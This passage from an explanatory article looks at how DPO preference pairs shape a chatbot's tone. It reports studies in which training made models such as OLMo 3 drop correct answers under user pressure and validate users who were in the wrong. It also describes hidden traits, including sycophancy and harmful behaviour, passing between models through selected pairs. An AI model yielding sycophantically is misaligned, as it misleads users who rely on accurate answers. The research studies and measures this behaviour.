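To check medical knowledge, Tsai and Chen measured how many words the replies shared with the doctors' originals, though shared words are weak evidence of sound advice. DPO scored 23.8, against 12.8 for the untrained model and 27.3 for SFT. They explain that DPO scored lower than SFT because both replies in a pair contain the doctor's information, so DPO has little to learn from it. This explanation fits the way the loss works.

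Their sample replies show the drawback more clearly. A patient with burning pain in the feet asked whether a test could show if the nerves were dead or only damaged. The SFT model's reply suggested a neurologist and an MRI scan of the spine, and named two drugs. The DPO model's reply offered an appointment, unspecified treatments and a lot of reassurance, but didn't mention a test. In another case, the DPO model proposed antiretroviral drugs for someone who had tested negative for HIV several times over three months. A model this small is a poor source of medical advice whatever its tone, and the SFT model's reply to the same patient was no better, with the statement that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV".

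### Scoring the model's own replies

A developer can avoid the mismatch between writers by sampling several replies from one model and having a second model, the judge, pick the best and the worst. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for attributional reframing, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy that changes how people explain bad events to themselves. For example, "This failure proves I'm worthless" might become "This was a tough situation, not a reflection of my abilities".

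Their judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how far it shifted the explanation, whether it avoided catastrophising, how coherent it was and whether it encouraged coping. The reply's overall score was the average of the four. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a pair if their scores differed by at least 0.5, a minimum that removes pairs in which the judge's choice might be noise. The researchers also dropped near-duplicates.

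DPO on these pairs raised the score for shifting the explanation by an average of 0.57 across two models. On the hardest task, presenting a permanent cause as temporary, the coping score rose by 1.11. SFT on the chosen replies alone produced much smaller gains and lowered coherence by 0.19, while DPO raised it by 0.08.

Pairs built this way reflect the judge's preferences, and a model can learn to score well with the judge without writing better replies. Zhou and colleagues checked for this with measures that didn't use the scoring rules, and found good signs that the replies had improved. Absolutist words became about half as frequent. In 100 blind comparisons of replies from before and after training, a human expert chose the trained model's reply 84 times and a different language model chose it 79 times.

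None of the four scores measures whether the new explanation is true. If our learner driver failed from too little practice, a reply that blames a difficult test route would make the kind of shift the judge scores highly but give worse advice. Zhou and colleagues warn that mechanically forcing such shifts could harm people facing real adversity.

Developers have also paired replies that express opposite emotions, and ranked replies by a score for human-likeness.

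### What human labels contain

Human comparisons come closest to what users like, but they mix many tastes in one label. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that between five and ten simple concepts, such as a reply having several paragraphs and headers, account for much of the signal in each of six widely studied datasets. A later version, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that a few interpretable features explain most of what the labels encode across seven datasets.

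*Dataset Featurization* (2025) lists the features that best predict the labels in two of the best-known preference collections, Anthropic's dialogues and SHP. In Anthropic's dialogues, the strongest predictors of a preferred response were educational content and clear, distinct sections. In SHP, they included surprise, length and detail. A developer who trained on either collection hoping for a kinder chatbot might get one that writes longer and better-organised answers.

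Labellers may also favour replies that accept the user's premise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if they do, a reward model trained on their choices can learn that "agreement is good". DPO fits its implicit reward to the same choices, so the argument applies to it too.

### Length as a confound

Length is the best-studied accidental feature. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured it in two human-labelled datasets. In Anthropic's dialogues, chosen replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of only 5%. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet models trained on these pairs with DPO wrote replies about twice as long on average, well beyond the typical length of the chosen replies.

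The policy can overshoot because a comparison marks which reply is better but not how far to move in that direction. A file in which longer replies tend to win sets no limit at 80 tokens, and the margin on a pair can keep growing after the policy has passed that length. The soothing doctor's replies, which repeat reassurance and leave out tests, may be a similar overshoot in tone.

Park and colleagues corrected for length by subtracting $\alpha$ points of reward per token from the objective. Following the same derivation as before gives the loss

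$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a reply. If the chosen reply is longer, the extra term makes the pair look partly solved already, so the pair pushes less hard. Take a pair in which the chosen reply is 50 tokens longer and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the value used for the dialogues. The extra term is 0.5, which makes the pair's first push about a quarter weaker than usual. If the chosen reply were 50 tokens shorter, the push would be about a quarter stronger.

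With the correction, replies stayed much closer to their original length. Raising beta also shortens replies, but it limits the changes you want too. Park and colleagues compared corrected models with high-beta models that wrote equally long replies. With GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected models' win rates were nearly 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries.

The length correction works best when some of the preferred replies in the dataset are short. If every warm reply is about 40 tokens longer than the curt reply it is paired with, the correction weakens every pair equally. It then limits warmth as much as length, because no pair distinguishes the two.

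### One label for two decisions

A single preference label can also cover two decisions that the developer cares about separately. Someone comforting a friend first decides what to do (ask a question, reassure, suggest a next step) and then how to word it. *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied this in emotional support conversations where every reply is labelled with one of eight strategies.

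Suppose a learner driver needs reassurance, and the rejected reply offers it in a stock phrase. Reassurance is the right strategy and only the wording is bad, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole reply, so reassurance becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by training models on two sets of pairs. The rejected replies in the first set had the right strategy but bad wording, while those in the second had a bad strategy as well. Models trained on the first set were worse at choosing strategies than models trained on the second.

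To fix this, they trained two models. A planner learned to choose the strategy by training on 21,370 pairs of strategies, and a writer learned the wording by training on 11,887 pairs of replies that followed the same, correct strategy. Both went through SFT before DPO. The table compares them with ordinary DPO, which trains one model on strategy and wording together. Bias is the tendency to overuse some strategies and neglect others, so lower is better. A language model gave the other scores, on a five-point scale.

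| | Bias | Empathy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary DPO | 0.28 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, separate pairs | 0.15 | 2.64 | 2.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary DPO | 0.30 | 2.36 | 2.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, separate pairs | 0.22 | 2.54 | 2.02 |

Separating the labels reduced bias and raised empathy in both models, but slightly lowered helpfulness. Three psychology experts who compared 100 of the Llama replies preferred the separated version on helpfulness too, so that loss may be an artefact of the automatic scoring. Cleaner labels account for only part of the gain, because splitting the work between two models had already lowered Llama's bias from 0.26 to 0.23 at the SFT stage. Even in the best case, only 27% of replies were free of the errors the researchers looked for, such as misreading the emotion.

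In the new pairs, the chosen replies average 125 characters and the rejected ones 84, so the writer could still learn that longer replies are more empathetic.

### Isolating tone

The obvious remedy is to write pairs that differ only in tone. For the learner driver, the chosen reply might be "I'm sorry, that's rough. It's ten working days, and you can book online." The rejected one might be "The required waiting period is ten working days. Use the website to book." Both have 13 words and give the same facts. In other pairs, the chosen reply should be warm without apologising, or training will favour the phrase "I'm sorry" rather than warmth in general.

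Perfect matching is hard over thousands of pairs, so some developers cancel the unwanted feature instead. Moya and colleagues add ties, pairs of equally good replies that differ only in the unwanted feature, with the winner chosen at random. To cancel length, a developer could pair a short warm reply with a long one that is equally warm and informative. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss on a tie is

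$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)+\log\sigma(-\beta m)\big],$$

which is lowest when the margin is zero. The tie therefore works against any preference for length that the policy has acquired, and has no effect if the policy has none. For this reason Moya and colleagues suggest first training on the ordinary pairs and then adding the ties with the largest margins, whichever reply is ahead. In their tests this needed fewer ties than a random selection for a comparable effect.

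Yamamoto and Kawahara used fixed labels instead of random ones. They reversed the label on every pair in which both answers were correct, and weighted those pairs so that the differences in style summed to zero. For example, if two pairs differ in factual accuracy and three differ only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of two thirds, because 2 − 3 × ⅔ = 0. Accuracy improved with this method but not with ordinary DPO.

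Even after matching and cancelling, if the warm reply is correct in every pair, the file contains no example of an accurate reply being preferred to a warm but wrong one. A developer can add pairs in which the warm reply is wrong and is rejected.

| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, correct | Curt, correct | Prefer warmth when the facts are equal |
| Warm, correct | Warm, wrong | Prefer accuracy when the tone is equal |
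| Curt, correct | Warm, wrong | Put accuracy before warmth |

The weighted-sum policy described earlier ranks the pair in the bottom row correctly only if accuracy has a larger weight than warmth. Each such pair also pushes warmth down. In a file with 60 pairs of the top kind and 20 of each of the others, the average difference in warmth would be 0.4, compared with 1 in a file of top-row pairs alone. The errors also need to cover many subjects, because accuracy isn't a surface feature like an emoji, and a model could learn the waiting time for a driving test without becoming more careful about anything else.

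Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, balanced a file of preference pairs in a similar way to reduce sycophancy. Each prompt stated a belief about the answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was right. If the belief was wrong, the chosen reply disagreed and gave the correct answer, and the rejected reply agreed. If the belief was right, the chosen reply agreed and the rejected one wrongly disagreed. If the file had contained only wrong beliefs, the chosen reply would always have disagreed, and the model could have learned to contradict everybody. Because the chosen reply agrees in half the pairs, the model can fit the labels only by taking account of whether the user is right.

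After DPO on 1,000 such pairs with beta at 0.1, Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 28% to 2%, and the smaller Gemma-2-2B-IT's rate fell from 52% to 28%. The tests used single-turn trivia questions with fixed wording, a much simpler setting than a conversation with someone who is upset.

Pandey also trained control models on the same prompts, with replies from the same pool but labels assigned at random. The controls had as much training on the same kind of text, but no consistent preference to learn. A developer could run this control on tone pairs. Any change that also appeared with shuffled labels, such as a drop in accuracy, would come from the training process or the text, not from the preference for warmth. All these methods depend on the developer knowing which features to match or balance, and some differences between chosen and rejected replies aren't visible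 in any single pair.

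## Traits that pairs pass on without showing them

Two replies can match in length, facts and warmth and still differ in a way no reader would notice. This can happen when one model writes all the chosen replies in a dataset and another writes all the rejected ones. The two models may give nearly the same reply to a single prompt, but their habits differ over thousands of prompts, and every difference in habit also distinguishes the chosen replies from the rejected ones.

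### Labels that identify the writer

Write $p_C$ for the probabilities that the chosen replies' writer assigns to replies, and $p_R$ for those of the rejected replies' writer. Suppose someone shuffles a pair and asks us which of its replies, $a$ or $b$, is the chosen one. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a\text{ is the chosen reply})=\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)+p_C(b)\,p_R(a)}=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}.$$

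When one writer supplies all the preferred replies and another supplies all the rejected ones, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the log-ratio of the two writers' probabilities as the reward. No other reward fits the labels better. This reward is high for any reply that is typical of the first writer and untypical of the second, whether the difference is in accuracy, kindness or the use of semicolons.

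The formula for the best policy then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose beta is 1 and the chosen writer apologises to our learner driver 60% of the time, the rejected writer 20% and the reference model 30%. The factor is 3 for an apology and 0.5 for no apology, so the best policy apologises 72% of the time, more than either writer. DPO moves the policy in the direction from the rejected writer to the chosen one, so it can overshoot the chosen writer, as it did with length.

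*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* calculates how well one feature predicts the label when one writer supplies the chosen replies and another the rejected ones. If the feature appears in a share $f_C$ of the chosen writer's replies and $f_R$ of the other's, someone who saw only that feature could pick the chosen reply with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|f_C-f_R|$. With bullet points in 80% of one writer's replies and 30% of the other's, that is 75%. An average over the whole file can hide such differences. One writer might use more bullet points than the other on maths questions and fewer in personal advice, and a model can learn both differences even if they cancel overall. With many writers, the heavy user of bullet points sometimes writes the chosen reply and sometimes the rejected one, which weakens the link between bullet points and the label, unless better models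 generally use more of them.

### Delta learning

Developers take all the chosen replies from one model and all the rejected replies from another because it is cheap. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed using a smaller model from the same family for the rejected replies, with no judge. They argue that the gap in quality (the delta) matters more than how good either reply is.

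The simplest experiment concerned style. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 bold headings per reply on average. After DPO on pairs in which a reply with three headings was preferred to one with two, it used 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. SFT on the three-heading replies instead lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. Every reply in the training pairs had fewer headings than the model already produced, so the model had learned to add headings only from the difference within each pair.

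The same method worked for general ability. Geng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on replies from Qwen 2.5 3B paired with replies from the smaller 1.5B version. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which required much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it preferred the 3B model's reply 80.5% of the time.

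Other researchers have had less success. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a 1-billion-parameter model gained 4.8 points over four benchmarks when trained on pairs by many writers, but lost 0.1 on average when trained on pairs by two. The Allen Institute for AI still used the recipe in OLMo 3, a major open model. About 125,000 of its preference pairs set a reply from Qwen3-32B against one from Qwen3-0.6B, which has roughly a fiftieth of the parameters. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse replies from those written by a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the two main kinds of pair improved different skills, so the developers combined them.

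### How OLMo 3 learned to give way

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a side effect of this recipe. In the first turn of their two-turn test, a user asks a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and the model answers correctly. The user then objects without offering an alternative, in one of 11 ways that range from "Are you sure?" to "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The score is the share of conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer. All 49 models in the study could answer the 1,000 questions used, so a switch is unlikely to come from ignorance.

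OLMo 3 7B gave way in 12% of conversations after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 56.3% to 57.5% at the DPO stage, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

To find the cause, Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage separately on each half of the data. The rate was 21% with the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged and 35% with the delta-learning pairs. They then had nine models from three families generate new replies to the same prompts, and trained 15 versions of OLMo 3, each on replies from a different pair of those models. The log of the ratio between the two models' own rates accounted for 76% of the variance in the rates of the trained versions.

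The table shows some of these versions. The rates come from the paper's appendix, where the figure for the original delta-learning pairs is 38%, compared with 35% in the main text. All the versions started from the SFT model, which had a rate of 12%.

| Chosen writer (own rate) | Rejected writer (own rate) | Ratio | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (14%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 23 | 38% |
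| Qwen3-4B (7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 11 | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B (14%) | Qwen3-14B (5%) | 2.6 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (45%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26%) | 1.7 | 14% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46%) | OLMo 2 32B (27%) | 1.7 | 18% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27%) | OLMo 2 7B (46%) | 0.6 | 12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (14%) | 0.04 | 0.6% |

How often the chosen writer gives way is a poor guide to how often the trained model will. Llama 3.1 8B gives way almost half the time, yet training on its replies as the chosen ones raised OLMo 3's rate only to 14% when Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected replies, and to 22% when Llama 3.2 1B did. Qwen3-4B seldom gives way, but it does so 11 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the model trained to prefer its replies over Qwen3-0.6B's gave way in 28% of conversations. That rate is higher than either writer's, as was also the case with bold headings.

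Reversing the original labels lowered the rate to 0.6%, but this is not a good fix because the reversed pairs train the model to write like a very small one. Accuracy on MMLU fell to 39%, largely because a fifth of the answers hit the length limit before the model chose an option.

In the Qwen pairs, the chosen writer is usually the larger and better model as well as the more sycophantic one, so the gap in quality might explain the results instead. The OLMo 2 pairs help to separate the two explanations because the larger model gives way less. Training on the larger model's replies as chosen left the rate at 12%, and training on the smaller model's raised it to 18%, as the ratio predicts. The ratio also predicts a small rise for a different pair, because Qwen3-4B gives way slightly more than Qwen3-14B, but the trained model's rate fell to 7%. The ratio is a good predictor, but it misses some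 other factor, probably related to size or quality.

The algebra at the start of this section doesn't guarantee any of these results, because it covers replies to the prompts in the file, and the test uses challenges that the file hardly contains. Blank and colleagues use the ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates as a rough substitute for the ratio of their probabilities, and the evidence for that step is the correlation itself. One possible explanation, from MIT lecture notes, is that training of this kind amplifies tendencies the model already has, and that many weak correlations in the data can add up to a visible change.

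The rejected replies matter a great deal. SFT on the chosen replies alone raised the rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other training methods that learn from both good and bad replies raised it at least as much as DPO did, to between 32% and 45%. Two of them, ORPO and SimPO, don't use a reference model, so the effect doesn't depend on DPO's way of measuring change against one.

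### Searching the file for the cause

Blank and colleagues found no pairs that showed a model giving in to a user, so the developers had none to delete. Only 4% of the data had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 conversations. In those, the user was usually asking for something the previous reply had missed, and both replies in the pair provided it.

Training on these pairs made the model easier to talk out of a right answer, even though the labels, taken at face value, teach it to correct people. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains the problem by chosen replies agreeing with users more in general, but the ratings of these pairs did not show that pattern. A language model rated every pair for agreement with the user's view, and about 6% of both chosen and rejected replies agreed. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen reply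 11% of the time. When only one endorsed a true belief, it was the chosen reply 87% of the time.

The researchers next used the model's internal state to look for the responsible pairs. They measured how that state changed between SFT and DPO on the test questions, then ranked pairs by how closely the difference between chosen and rejected replies matched that change. In earlier work, dropping 30,000 pairs by this method had removed 63% of another unwanted behaviour, but here dropping 60,000 had little effect.

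They also tried a selection method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Their prompt began "You yield to social pressure." Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs made OLMo 3 at most 3 points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones, and made no difference under the developers' own training settings. In an older collection of pairs by many writers, the same method did find a subset that made the model more sycophantic.

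The rate depended on the number of pairs. Training on a random 10,000 of the delta-learning pairs brought it to 14%, 20,000 to 18%, 50,000 to 27% and 100,000 to 33%. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole file, which is consistent with the two writers differing in the same way in every pair.

### The case that sycophancy comes from earlier training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B were trained with DPO, and SmolLM3 3B was trained with APO, a similar method.

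One benchmark measures how often the model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question. In another, a user describes their background and opinions, then asks a related question, and the score is how often the model sides with the user (50% would be neutral). The last covers personal advice and averages measures such as comforting the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's assumptions. Each cell gives the score after SFT, then after preference training.

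| | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% | 53.4% → 48.0% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% |
| Social sycophancy in advice | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% | 76.6% → 74.2% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The SFT models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training, so for these models and tests, most of the sycophancy was present before that training began.

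Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal state that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and scored samples of the data along it. Preference data scored about the same per example as SFT data for SmolLM3, a little higher for OLMo 3 and a little lower for Tülu 3. But SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from SFT.

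The part of the argument that traces sycophancy to the SFT data is weaker. The top dataset for OLMo 3 consists of maths word problems about invented people, such as a farmer who weighs his cows to check a news report, and it is hard to see what is sycophantic about them. The direction may partly track cheerful wording and named characters. Counting examples also gives little indication of how strongly each one influences the model, and in all three models the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones. Models that had been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so some of the sycophancy may come indirectly from preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this.

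### The two studies on the same model

Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, where delta learning supplied almost half the pairs. Both studies therefore find that DPO made this model more sycophantic, but they disagree about how much. For giving up a correct answer, Blank and colleagues report a 19-point rise, while Yang and colleagues report a 3-point rise.

The wording of the challenge explains much of the gap. In Yang and colleagues' test, the user always names a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation to support it. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges that name a wrong answer, but left them out of their main figures.

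| Test of OLMo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, no answer named | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, maths, wrong answer named | 46.9% | 53.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine, wrong answer named | 86.7% | 82.2% |

When the user supplied a wrong option, the SFT model nearly always adopted it, so DPO had little room to increase the rate. The rate was also high on medical questions before DPO. On maths questions, though, the SFT model held firm more than half the time and DPO still raised the rate by only 6.6 points, which a ceiling can't explain. Perhaps a model that can rework a sum is harder to persuade. The maths and medical tests also present half of their wrong answers before the model has answered, which measures whether it accepts a bad hint rather than whether it abandons its own answer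 under pressure. Differences between the tests account for a good part of the disagreement, but nobody has measured how much by running both on the same questions.

The two studies' results agree better for Tülu 3. Its official DPO stage, which used pairs drawn from many models, lowered the rate of giving way from 11% to 7% in one study and from 51% to 45% in the other. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu prompts but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write the replies, the rate rose to 27%. So DPO can raise or lower the rate, depending on which models write the replies.

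SmolLM3 is a possible exception to this account. Part of its preference data came from the same two Qwen models, yet none of its three scores rose. Those pairs contain written-out reasoning, but Yang and colleagues tested the model with its reasoning mode off. That difference may explain the result, though nobody has checked.

Some prompts in the advice benchmark are Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. At the DPO stage, the share of OLMo 3's replies that offered these writers emotional validation rose from 74% to 88%, while the share that accepted their version of events fell from 88% to 71%. The benchmark's headline average leaves out the second measure. The model's developers had chosen the preference pairs for general quality, so warmth may be one of the traits that pairs pass on without showing them.

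### What this means for tone data

None of the tone experiments in the previous section tested whether their models gave way more easily after training, so the consequences for tone are inferred from work on general-purpose data.

OpenAI's brand-voice file had a single model write both sides, under a friendly system prompt and a terse one. For the algebra, those are two writers. The reward that best explains the labels is

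$$r(y)=\log p(y\mid x,\text{friendly prompt})-\log p(y\mid x,\text{terse prompt}),$$

which includes every habit that differs between the two prompts. If the friendly prompt also makes the model quicker to back down, a file of questions about parcels and refunds could pass that on without containing a single argument.

Some evidence suggests that a system prompt can leave this kind of trace. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the selection method described above to 740,000 ordinary preference pairs, using prompts for sycophancy or harmful behaviour, and kept 25,000 pairs for each trait. DPO on those pairs strengthened the intended trait in the model that scored them and in four unrelated models. Because the pairs were selected deliberately, the experiment shows that a prompt can pass on a trait this way, but not how often a friendly prompt would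 do so by accident.

A developer can't predict a prompt's side effects from its wording. While choosing a prompt for their own selection, Blank and colleagues found that telling OLMo 3 to change its answer whenever someone disputed it raised its rate of giving way by 16 points, while telling it to be "extremely sycophantic" and always agree with the user raised the rate by less than one point.

Taking the warm replies from a stronger model introduces more differences between the chosen and rejected replies. In Tsai and Chen's medical data, GPT-4o mini wrote the chosen replies and doctors wrote the rejected ones. If GPT-4o mini and the doctors differed in how readily they contradict a patient, training on these pairs would favour GPT-4o mini's habit, even if no patient in the data was wrong about anything.

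Choosing a writer from an unrelated model family doesn't reliably prevent hidden traits from being passed on. In Anthropic's experiments, models trained by SFT on number sequences from another model picked up its favourite animal, but not reliably when the two came from different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang and Anand, 2026) has since reported such transfer between models with different architectures and training data. In the OLMo 3 experiments, the Qwen and Llama writers also changed a model from a different family.

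The small size of most tone datasets may offer some protection. Ten thousand delta-learning pairs raised OLMo 3's rate by only 2 points, and many tone datasets are smaller. But those runs went through the data once at a low learning rate, and the figure may not apply to tone training, which often makes several passes.

A developer can measure the risk before generating any data by giving both writers the two-turn test under the system prompts they will use. If the warm writer gives way five times as often as the curt one, the pairs are likely to teach more than warmth. Sampling both replies from one model and letting a judge choose, as Zhou and colleagues did, avoids the difference between writers. Using many writers doesn't remove the risk, since the GPT-judged half of OLMo 3's data still raised the rate from 12% to 21%. The trained model needs the same test, with some challenges that name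 an answer and some that don't. OLMo 3 would have seemed unchanged if tested only with challenges that name an answer.

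## How beta and the frozen reference limit change

Preference pairs can teach a chatbot more than its developer intended, and DPO's built-in protection against this is the frozen reference model. In theory, beta sets how far the policy may move from that model. OpenAI tells its customers that beta is a number between 0 and 2, with high values favouring the model's previous behaviour and low values favouring the new preferences. That is correct for the optimal policy in the derivation. In a training run, the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of training also matter, and they can reverse beta's effect.

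### What freezing the reference does

The reference gives DPO a fixed zero point. Write $\Delta$ for the policy's log-probability of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference under the reference. The margin can then be written as

$$m=\Delta-\Delta_{\text{ref}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the zero point. If a developer updated the reference to match the policy after every step, each step would start from a margin of zero. The push from a pair would then never fade, however much the model had already changed.

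The worked pair showed that the loss can be low while the policy still favours the rejected reply. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". In its example, beta is 1, the reference puts the rejected reply 3 nats ahead, and training has cut that lead to 1 nat. The pair's gradient weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, while a loss without a reference would give it six times that weight.

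The reference model often favours the rejected reply. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs, Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model with earlier preference training did so about 45% of the time. The share is probably higher in tone data, because warm replies tend to be longer and so have lower log-probabilities.

### One letter, two temperatures

A temperature is a number that flattens a probability distribution when high and sharpens it when low. Beta is a temperature in the formula for the optimal policy, which divides the reward by beta, but an inverse temperature in the loss, which multiplies the log-ratios by beta.

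| | Where beta appears | Role | Effect of a high beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,r/\beta}$ | Temperature | A given reward changes the policy less |
| Loss | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | Inverse temperature | A smaller margin is enough to fit the label |

The two roles are consistent, since a high beta goes with a small change in both, but the literature often confuses them. When defining the loss, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) calls beta a temperature, while *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls it an inverse temperature. Yuan and colleagues define beta as one divided by the strength of the KL penalty, then two equations later use it as the strength itself. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that the policy may move too far when beta is large, the reverse of the standard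 reading. Anyone copying a value of beta from a paper should check the formula it belongs to.

Kruzhilov (2026) shows in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that the beta in the loss is the strength of the KL penalty divided by the amount of noise in the labellers' choices. The usual derivation sets the noise to 1, and preference labels alone can't separate the two quantities.

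### Three ways to answer the learner driver

Suppose the reference model answers our learner driver curtly 60% of the time, politely 30% and warmly 10%, and the rewards for these replies are 0, 0.5 and 1. To find the optimal policy at a beta of 0.25, we multiply each share by $e^{\,r/0.25}$, which is 1 for the curt reply, 7.4 for the polite one and 54.6 for the warm one. The products are 0.6, 2.22 and 5.46, and we divide each by their sum to get the new shares.

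| Beta | Curt | Polite | Warm | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 2% | 98% | 2.18 |

The KL divergence in the third row is

$$0.07\log\frac{0.07}{0.6}+0.27\log\frac{0.27}{0.3}+0.66\log\frac{0.66}{0.1}\approx 1.06.$$

With these rewards, 73% of people prefer the warm reply to the curt one. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the warm reply 98% of the time and the curt reply about once in 3,700 attempts, even though 27% of people prefer the curt one. At a beta of 1, the curt reply remains the most common of the three, although it has the lowest reward.

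Lowering beta below 0.1 would change little here, because even a policy that always gave the warm reply would have a KL divergence of only 2.30 nats from the reference. A real chatbot's divergence can grow much larger, since it can produce a huge number of replies that are extremely rare under the reference.

The same pattern appears in the loss. For the implied preference to reach 95%, $\beta m$ must equal $\log 19$, or 2.94. The margin $m$ must therefore be 2.9 nats at a beta of 1 and 29 nats at a beta of 0.1. In the earlier example, the curt reply starts 20 nats ahead of the warm one. A margin of 2.9 nats leaves the curt reply 17 nats ahead, while a margin of 29 puts the warm reply 9 nats ahead.

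### Whether a high beta makes updates smaller

According to OpenAI's guide, a high beta preserves old behaviour because the sigmoid saturates at smaller differences in log-probability, so the weight updates are smaller. We can check this with the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which sets how strongly each pair affects the update.

| Margin (nats) | Beta 1 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
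| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.0049 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 30 | Almost 0 | 0.0047 | 0.0043 |

The explanation is right about saturation but wrong about the start of training, when a higher beta gives a larger factor. At a margin of zero the factor is $\beta/2$, so it is ten times as large for a beta of 1 as for a beta of 0.1. The two are equal at a margin of about 3 nats. By 10 nats the factor for a beta of 1 is almost zero, while the factor for a beta of 0.1 has shrunk much less.

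Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at betas from 0.0005 to 0.01 and found that the size of the first gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2%.

### Learning rate, optimiser and training time

How much the size of the early gradient matters depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate, so at the start of training, halving beta has the same effect as halving the learning rate. If beta is low enough, the weights hardly change.

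In Kruzhilov's runs with SGD, the KL divergence was largest at an intermediate beta. It reached 0.83 nats per token at 0.002, compared with 0.54 at 0.01, and was much smaller at the lowest values. A simple calculation gives the same shape. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops once its push falls below some small threshold $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)=\tau$ and solving for the margin gives

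$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right).$$

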